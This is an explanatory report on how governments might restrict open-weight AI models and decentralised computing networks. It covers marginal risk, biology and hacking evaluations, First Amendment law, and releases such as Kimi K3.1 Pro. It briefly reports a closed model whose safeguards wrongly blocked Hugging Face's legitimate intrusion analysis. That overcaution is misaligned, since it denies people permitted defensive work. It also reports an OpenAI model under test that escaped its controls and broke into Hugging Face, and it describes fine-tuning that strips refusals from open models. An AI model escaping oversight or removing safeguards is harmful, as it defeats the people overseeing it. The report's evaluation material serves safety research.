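# Regulatory Tools for Restricting Open-Weight AI Models and Decentralised Computing Networks

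## What open-weight models and decentralised computing networks are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, for anyone to download. A decentralised computing network is a pool of computers with many different owners, who rent out or contribute their processors under shared software rules, often for payment in crypto tokens. The two technologies are separate, and most open-weight models come from ordinary companies with ordinary data centres. They raise a common legal problem, though, because most AI rules place duties on one company that controls a model or the machines it runs on. A developer that has published its weights no longer controls the model, and a network with hundreds of owners may have no company that controls the machines. Governments, mainly in the United States and the European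 Union, have used or proposed several tools in response, including export controls, approval before release, liability for harm and duties on suppliers of computing power.

### Weights, and what a person can do with the file

A language model converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with its weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights start out random. Training gradually adjusts them to improve the model's predictions, and when training stops they hold what the model has learned. The program that runs these calculations is small compared with the weights and often public. The law review article *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) points out that even complete access to the code would not let anyone predict how a model behaves, because that depends largely on the weights.

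Open-weight models can be very large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. It uses only 104 billion of them for any one fragment of text, because it sends each fragment to only 16 of its 896 specialised blocks. Moonshot stores the weights at roughly four bits each, and the newsletter Interconnected reported that the whole download is 1.56 terabytes. That fits on an external hard disk, but the machine that the model card lists as compatible for running the model is a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips.

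Anyone who has an open-weight model's file and the necessary hardware can run the model without an account, a payment or the developer's knowledge. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes a case from mid-2026 in which an OpenAI model under test escaped its controls and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed American model, whose safeguards wrongly flagged the requests as hacking and blocked them. It then did the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

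The holder of the file can also copy, share and change it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, at a small part of the original cost, to change its behaviour. Singapore's national model and one that Rio de Janeiro's city government published in June 2026 both build on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*). Fine-tuning can also remove a developer's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident while training a model for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the change. *Merging* combines models without further training. If two models started from the same original, a user can average their weights, number by number, and often get a single model with some of the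 abilities of both.

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Each download is a complete copy that works without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the download page, and a court can order it to, but this does not remove copies already stored in other countries, and nobody has a list of who holds them. The developer also cannot push a correction to existing copies, as a phone maker can to its phones. It can release a safer version, but people who hold the old one can ignore it.

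On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5. Anthropic could withdraw the models because customers never had the weights. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for download, and no order to Z.ai could have cut off access to the copies already made.

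### Open weights, open source and access over an interface

Customers can use a closed model such as Fable 5 only through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model. The model runs on machines under the developer's control, and customers receive only its answers. The developer can log or refuse requests and close accounts. Some companies offer both kinds of access. Moonshot, for example, sells access to Kimi K3 through an API and also gives away the model's weights.

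*Open source* is an older and stricter idea than open weights. In software, it means source code licensed so that anyone can use, study, change and share it. For AI models, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. Few prominent models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required information about training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists several fully open models, including OLMo from the American research institute Ai2. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

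Licences also vary. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. The main condition of Kimi K3's own licence, quoted by Willison (2026), is that a company selling access to hosted models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Moonshot therefore calls the model "open weight" and never "open source". Interconnected reckons that almost every cloud platform that resells models is over the threshold. Such a condition can be enforced against hosts, because they advertise what they sell, but it is much harder to enforce against private users. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibited. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

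So "open" is a poor word to put in a statute without saying what is open. Nobel and colleagues propose "differential openness" in its place. They divide an AI system into seven parts, each of which somebody can open or close to its own degree:

- computing power
- data
- source code
- weights
- system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of each user's request
- operational controls and records, such as filters, logs and documentation
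- the people who do the work, and their freedom to move and share what they know

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret but publishes its system prompts. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral 7B but declined to describe its training data.

Weights are the most important part of a model to restrict, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without ever seeing its training data. Someone with the data and the training code but not the weights must first pay to repeat the training. Nobel and colleagues criticise policymakers for looking almost only at weights, which is a fair criticism on questions of competition or transparency.

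Even when a model's weights are secret, however, anyone with an API account can copy some of its abilities through *distillation*, which means training another model on its outputs. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. The timing casts doubt on that specific accusation, since Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in mid-July. Just Security quotes Lambert's view that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher. The news site The Decoder, however, treats Kimi K3's weak results at exploiting software flaws as some support for the accusation. Neither argument settles whether Moonshot used earlier American models.

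### Decentralised training and markets for computing power

Decentralised training means training one model on machines with different owners, connected over the ordinary internet. The American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights, this way in 2024. Thirty independent suppliers contributed machines on three continents, and machines joined and left during training. Each group of processors worked alone for a while and then sent the others a compressed summary of its changes to the weights, because the internet carries far less data per second than the cables inside a data centre. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many weights, and how far the method can scale is a separate technical question.

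Large developers also spread training runs over several sites, which is easy to confuse with decentralised computing. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across multiple data centres. It owned and controlled all the machines, so a regulator would still have had only one company to deal with.

A decentralised network can be a marketplace for computing power, whether or not the work involves training a model. On Akash Network, a customer posts a job, owners of machines bid to run it, and the customer picks a bid. The job may be a website, a fine-tuning run or a public chatbot. The network has its own token, AKT. Nobel and colleagues count decentralised networks among the attempts to widen access to chips, though they judge the results so far to be partial.

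Open-weight models and decentralised computing networks suit each other because a machine normally needs a model's weights to run it, and a developer that wants to keep its weights secret is unlikely to send them to strangers' computers.

### Open releases in late 2026

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), at a time when American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Moonshot launched the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and released its weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At launch, K3.1 Pro scored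 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

The main American releases include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and, since 1 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and is the first open-weight model Amazon has developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Europe's best-known current open-weight model is Mistral Large 4. Amazon (2026) reported that it scored 59.1 per cent on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, compared with 74.2 for Ergo and 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

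Chinese open-weight models carried under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many competing models. By mid-2026 they had roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models, Graylin and Rosenwasser report. These figures don't measure the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around, and the data leave out everyone who deals directly with OpenAI or Anthropic or runs a downloaded model privately. Hosting open models is nonetheless a large business. Fireworks, one such host, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in August 2026, which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

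How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on who measures the lag and what they measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily between releases, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out.

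Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking ability, six to seven months behind on that measure. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The Decoder reported that the gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025. A US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4, a prominent Chinese model, about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

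Estimates of the gap differ partly because the tests differ. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of seventeen benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private, perhaps because models pick up public questions in training. The gap also varies by subject. In Amazon's own runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Opus 5.5 on software engineering (77.9 to 71.3) but lower on a test of scientific work (35.7 to 61.2). Three to eight months is a reasonable overall range for the gap with closed models on public sale, though Raschka cautions that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

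### Where law can act

Many parties are involved between the production of chips and a model's effects on people. Nobel and colleagues stress how few companies operate at the start of this supply chain: Nvidia and Google dominate chip design, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential equipment. Later stages involve more parties that regulators could target.

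| Point | What happens there | Who could bear a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Companies design, make and sell processors | Chip designers, manufacturers, equipment makers, exporters and resellers |
| Data centres | Owners install processors and use them or rent them out | Data-centre operators, cloud companies, marketplaces such as Akash, individual owners of machines |
| Training | Someone trains a new model, or fine-tunes, merges or distils an existing one | The developer, whoever alters the model, the supplier of computing power; in decentralised training, the organiser and the contributors |
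| Release | The developer offers the weights for download | The developer, the website that publishes the file |
| Hosting | A company stores the weights for download or runs the model for customers | Repositories such as Hugging Face, hosts such as Fireworks, routing services such as OpenRouter |
| Use | A person or organisation puts the model to work | Businesses that build products on it, public bodies that buy it, individual users |
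| Harm | Somebody suffers injury or loss | The user, the business that deployed the model, whoever removed its safeguards, the host, the original developer |

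## How much danger a release adds

The case for restricting open-weight releases consists of five claims, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. The model enables people to do serious harm.
2. Its safeguards do not survive once the weights are public.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. The harm exceeds what people could do anyway with other models and tools.
5. A restriction would in fact reduce access.

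Most of the dispute is over how much a release adds. *Marginal risk* is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights, minus the expected harm if it does not. Expected harm is the sum of all the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability:

marginal risk = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release)

Suppose analysts expect criminals to carry out 100 serious attacks on hospitals next year with the tools they already have, and 104 if a new model is released. The marginal risk of the release is four attacks. This is true even if criminals use the new model in 60 of the 104 attacks, because they would have carried out 56 of those 60 with other tools. If hospitals use the same model to find and fix their weaknesses, the total may fall to 95, which would make the marginal risk negative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group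 of experts, presents marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight models, and compares them with other technologies as well as existing models.

### What the models enable people to do

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory found little effect on novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters switched off. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet-only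 group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures favoured the AI group a little. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. When they analysed all the tasks together, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

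The participants also used models from mid-2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates that open-weight model about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Anyone can therefore download a model newer than any in the trial. However, the trial gave everyone a stocked laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a virologist's skills, but poor evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

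For hacking, the evidence of dangerous ability is stronger and more recent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated corporate networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In joint tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 step 17, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. It did worse on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

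Kimi K3.1 Pro went further. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new ranges with stronger defences. The defences include real-time antivirus software, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. On one range, K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model completed the hardest range. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

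The best objection is that a cyber range is easier to attack than a real company. The Last Ones has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a way in. Özcan and colleagues, who favour caution, conceded in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. Headlines also exaggerate what these models can do. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but exploiting a bug is a separate task, and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on ExploitBench, against 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone told it to and gave it initial access, and many organisations have such networks.

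### Safeguards after release

Releasing a model's weights does not release the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers, and users can remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning. OpenAI staff did this to gpt-oss before its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and that the model kept its abilities. People outside the laboratories have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

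Some open models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so AISI did not need to alter it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models. It refused none of the biology requests from the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

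Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that closed models share this weakness. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, and researchers have used that service to strip a closed model's safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training job, close the account and repair the model. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) allows closed models a higher risk threshold than open ones, provided the company governs itself well.

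A more promising answer is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without most of the texts on dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed the 8 to 9 per cent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects and much worse on the filtered one. When the researchers tried to teach them that subject, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps.

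O'Brien and colleagues describe several limits to filtering. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The models were also small, and the tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI tried a milder treatment, roughly halving the amount of some biological text in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without that reduction. Filtering seems to suit precise facts that appear in few documents. It probably offers less protection against hacking, which draws on general programming skill that every developer wants its model to have.

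Almost everyone agrees that published weights cannot be recalled. The main consequence is that a developer's errors of judgement become permanent. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that they may have underestimated gpt-oss, since better tools or more data might have improved its performance. Recall matters less over time, because an old model adds almost no danger once stronger ones are free to download. Permanence can also help users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts it as a benefit that providers cannot change or discontinue a model that someone has come to depend on.

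### Comparing a release with its substitutes

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices real help in creating known threats. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general.

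Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained one version for biology, with practice in searching the web, and another for hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They then compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, and also compared the biology version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

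The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on every in-house biology test except one, where it led by a point. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. Training it to hack barely improved its hacking, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI judged the marginal risk small and released the weights.

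If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated gpt-oss's relative danger, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm. The comparison with o3 is more debatable. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. But an attacker has to use o3 on OpenAI's servers, where the company may notice, whereas gpt-oss can be run privately. Models with equal scores are therefore not necessarily equally dangerous, and the same applies to the December tests of Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro.

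Wallace and colleagues point out that marginal risk is also flawed as a legal test, because a series of releases can each add a little risk and together add a lot. If ten releases in a row each raise the expected harm by 5 per cent, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total rises by 63 per cent. Something similar happened between June and November 2026, when GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro took open models from an average of step 11 on The Last Ones to the level of Mythos 5 on harder ranges. A regulator who compared each model only with the one before might have allowed them all. Regulators could instead compare every release with the tools available on a fixed date, or set an absolute limit on dangerous ability. Either rule would sometimes block a release that adds no danger because an equivalent is already available.

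### What a national rule gains when a foreign model follows

Suppose the United States forbids its developers to publish models above a certain level of hacking ability, and six months later a foreign company publishes an equivalent. Suppose also that attackers with such a model cause $20 million of extra damage a month. The damage falls to $10 million a month once defenders have spent six months using a model of the same ability to fix weaknesses. (These figures are invented.) Without the rule, the American model comes out at once, and over two years the damage is six months at $20 million plus eighteen at $10 million, or $300 million. The saving from the rule depends on what else is available:

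| Situation | Damage over two years with the rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can use an equivalent closed model from the start | Nothing for 6 months, then 18 at $10 million: $180 million | $120 million |
| Defenders have to wait for the foreign open model | Nothing for 6 months, then 6 at $20 million and 12 at $10 million: $240 million | $60 million |
| An equivalent foreign open model is already out | 6 months at $20 million, then 18 at $10 million: $300 million | None |

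Even in the best case, most of the damage still happens, but the rule gives defenders time. That time is worth twice as much if they have a strong closed model to work with. AISI similarly treats the lag between closed and open models as a period for defenders to prepare.

If the rule covered each new generation of models, and foreign developers stayed six months behind each time, the saving would recur. If the foreign company had planned to build on the American release, the delay might be longer than six months. The table also leaves out some of the rule's drawbacks, such as lost research and customers who move to the foreign model and stay there.

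The last row best matches the situation in December 2026. A rule binding only American developers would matter only for models more dangerous than K3.1 Pro. Banning Amazon from releasing Ergo, which trails K3.1 Pro on general tests, would probably have achieved nothing.

### Defenders, researchers and competitors

Attackers and defenders can download the same model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists code review, sorting reported flaws and investigating break-ins as defensive uses, and scouting targets as an offensive one. Safeguards can get in defenders' way, as they did in mid-2026 when a closed model blocked Hugging Face's investigators and GLM-5.2 did not. Open models are also cheap for both sides. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, a long run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and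 $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release depends largely on how fast each can act. A large software company can fix a flaw within days of finding it, but a small hospital may run old software for years, and an attacker needs to find only one such hospital. Defence is slower in biology, because a new vaccine takes months at best and then has to reach people. The argument that open models help defenders is therefore fairly strong for hacking and weak for biology. It is weaker for hacking too if defenders can get an equally capable closed model, without its safeguards, some months before attackers get an open one.

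Much safety research requires access to a model's weights. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on them for some of its work, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the difference. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also depended on the open release. Its staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own servers, without sending any questions to Z.ai.

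The economic benefits are harder to measure. Open models give customers an alternative when a closed developer raises its prices or withdraws a product. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent to national incomes in the long run, but they acknowledge that few studies cover open-weight AI specifically. Marginal risk includes the benefits of research and competition only where they prevent harm, so a release can have a positive marginal risk and still be worth allowing.

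### The displacement argument

Gomes argues that a restriction may move risk to less supervised places without reducing it. If governments cut off access to open models and offer nothing in return, Gomes expects more informal use that nobody can audit, greater dependence on foreign cloud companies and a shift to providers outside Western rules. Poorer countries would suffer most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the processors needed for AI. Elsewhere, a small downloaded model that runs on ordinary servers is one of the few ways to have AI under local control.

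The evidence for displacement comes mostly from related subjects. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees used AI tools that their employers prohibited. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but a restriction can reduce total use even if some people evade it. To tell whether a restriction on weights does so, one would need figures for use before and after it, which neither example includes.

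The argument also holds only if someone supervised the activity before the restriction. That is a reasonable assumption for a business that rents an open model from a host, because the host has customer accounts and can keep logs. But no one supervises a person who runs a downloaded model at home, with or without the restriction. Displacement is therefore a serious objection to rules that drive customers away from law-abiding hosts, but a weaker one to a rule on the first publication of weights.

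Gomes accepts that displacement would be smaller if governments paired a restriction with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. Gomes prefers allowing wide release and building checks into the chips that run the models, but concedes that older chips without such checks would stay in use for years.

### US policy since 2024

Marginal risk was already central to official American advice in 2024. In his executive order on AI, President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study open weights. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for growing risks and prepare to act on them.

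President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open releases. The government has nevertheless done much of the monitoring that the NTIA recommended, through CAISI. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in the first half of 2026 and had also reported on GLM-5.2 by July, when policymakers in Washington were arguing over whether to restrict Chinese models. CAISI has found much more to report than the NTIA did in 2024.

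However, monitoring leaves little time to act on the results. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. Neither body had any power over the company.

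## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

If Congress gave an agency the power to stop American developers from publishing weights, a developer would probably sue under the First Amendment, which forbids American governments to abridge the freedom of speech. The argument would run as follows:

1. Source code is speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas to each other.
2. Weights are like source code.
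3. A rule that forbids people to publish speech until an official approves it is a *prior restraint*, the form of censorship that American courts distrust most.
4. A licensing regime for weights is therefore unconstitutional, or at least needs strict procedural safeguards.

The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the NTIA's study of open weights, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Courts have accepted, with conditions, that source code can be speech. Lawyers disagree mainly about whether weights resemble source code.

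### The tests a court would apply

A court first decides whether the First Amendment covers an activity. The amendment covers writing, music and some conduct, such as burning a flag in protest. If the activity is not covered, the government needs only a rational reason for its law, and nearly every law meets that standard. If it is covered, the law may still stand, but the government must justify it under one of two tests.

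*Strict scrutiny* applies mainly to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive. *Intermediate scrutiny* applies when a law has some other aim and restricts speech as a side effect. The usual test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must restrict expression no more than that interest requires.

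The level of scrutiny would therefore depend largely on how Congress worded a rule on weights. A ban on models that criticise the government would face strict scrutiny, while a ban on models that can attack a company network unaided would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most, because it concerns what the models do.

Even intermediate scrutiny requires some evidence. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court's lead opinion required the government to show that the harm is real and that the law will materially reduce it. A model's marginal risk would therefore matter. The government would struggle to justify a ban on Amazon's Ergo, for example, while anyone can download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. But judges often defer to the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese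 owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

Prior restraints face additional rules. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A classic prior restraint bans publication outright, such as through a court order against a newspaper. Mark and Scher write that the government can justify one only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An administrative prior restraint is a system of permits.

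The leading case on permits is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction because the procedure gave film exhibitors too little protection. The Court required three safeguards:

- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the showing.
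- The courts must decide promptly.
- The censor must prove its case, so the exhibitor does not have to prove that the film deserves protection.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that content-neutral permit systems, such as those for large gatherings in parks, do not have to follow the full *Freedman* procedure. They need only clear standards and effective court review.

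### What courts have decided about software

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but encryption export rules required a government licence. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers' *source code*, the text that programmers write and read, was expression because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. It gave no opinion on *object code*, the machine instructions that other software produces from source code. The majority struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked the *Freedman* safeguards.

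*Bernstein* is the usual source of the slogan "code is speech", but it binds no court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its encryption rules and the dispute became moot.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes machines do things, the court called for intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

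*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most useful precedent for a government that wants to restrict weights. Eric Corley had posted a program for unlocking the copy protection on DVDs, in both source and object code. The Second Circuit accepted that both forms could be speech when one programmer sends them to another, but still ruled against him. Copyright law restricted the program because it unlocked DVDs, regardless of any ideas it expressed, and the court held that the restriction passed intermediate scrutiny.

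The most recent appeal ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. The federal government first restricted the company under export rules. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend those restrictions while the case continued, and in 2018 the State Department settled. The dispute then moved to New Jersey, which, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer.

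On 12 February 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge. Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider the type of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything. Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because playing a score is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine perform a task that expresses nothing.

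The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed's complaint had not explained what the files contained or how they worked. The company had declined a chance to add those details. The ruling looks unfavourable to developers of open-weight models, who would have to prove that their files communicate ideas. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), however, reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection for their code.

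The Supreme Court may settle the test for when the First Amendment covers code. In their petition, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) argue that the federal appeals courts now disagree, and ask whether it covers all communicative code or only code with further signs of expressiveness. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey initially chose not to respond. The Court requested a response in September, and the state filed one on 25 November. The Court has not yet announced whether it will hear the case.

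No court appears to have ruled on whether publishing weights is protected speech, and the nearest AI cases concern other questions. A federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised images of people, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Elon Musk's company xAI also failed to obtain an early order against a law on AI transparency. That case is now before the Ninth Circuit, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a brief supporting the law.

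In August 2026 another judge ruled that the Trump administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). By the same reasoning, an agency could not refuse a developer a licence because it disliked the developer's opinions, even if weights are not speech.

### Whether weights are like source code

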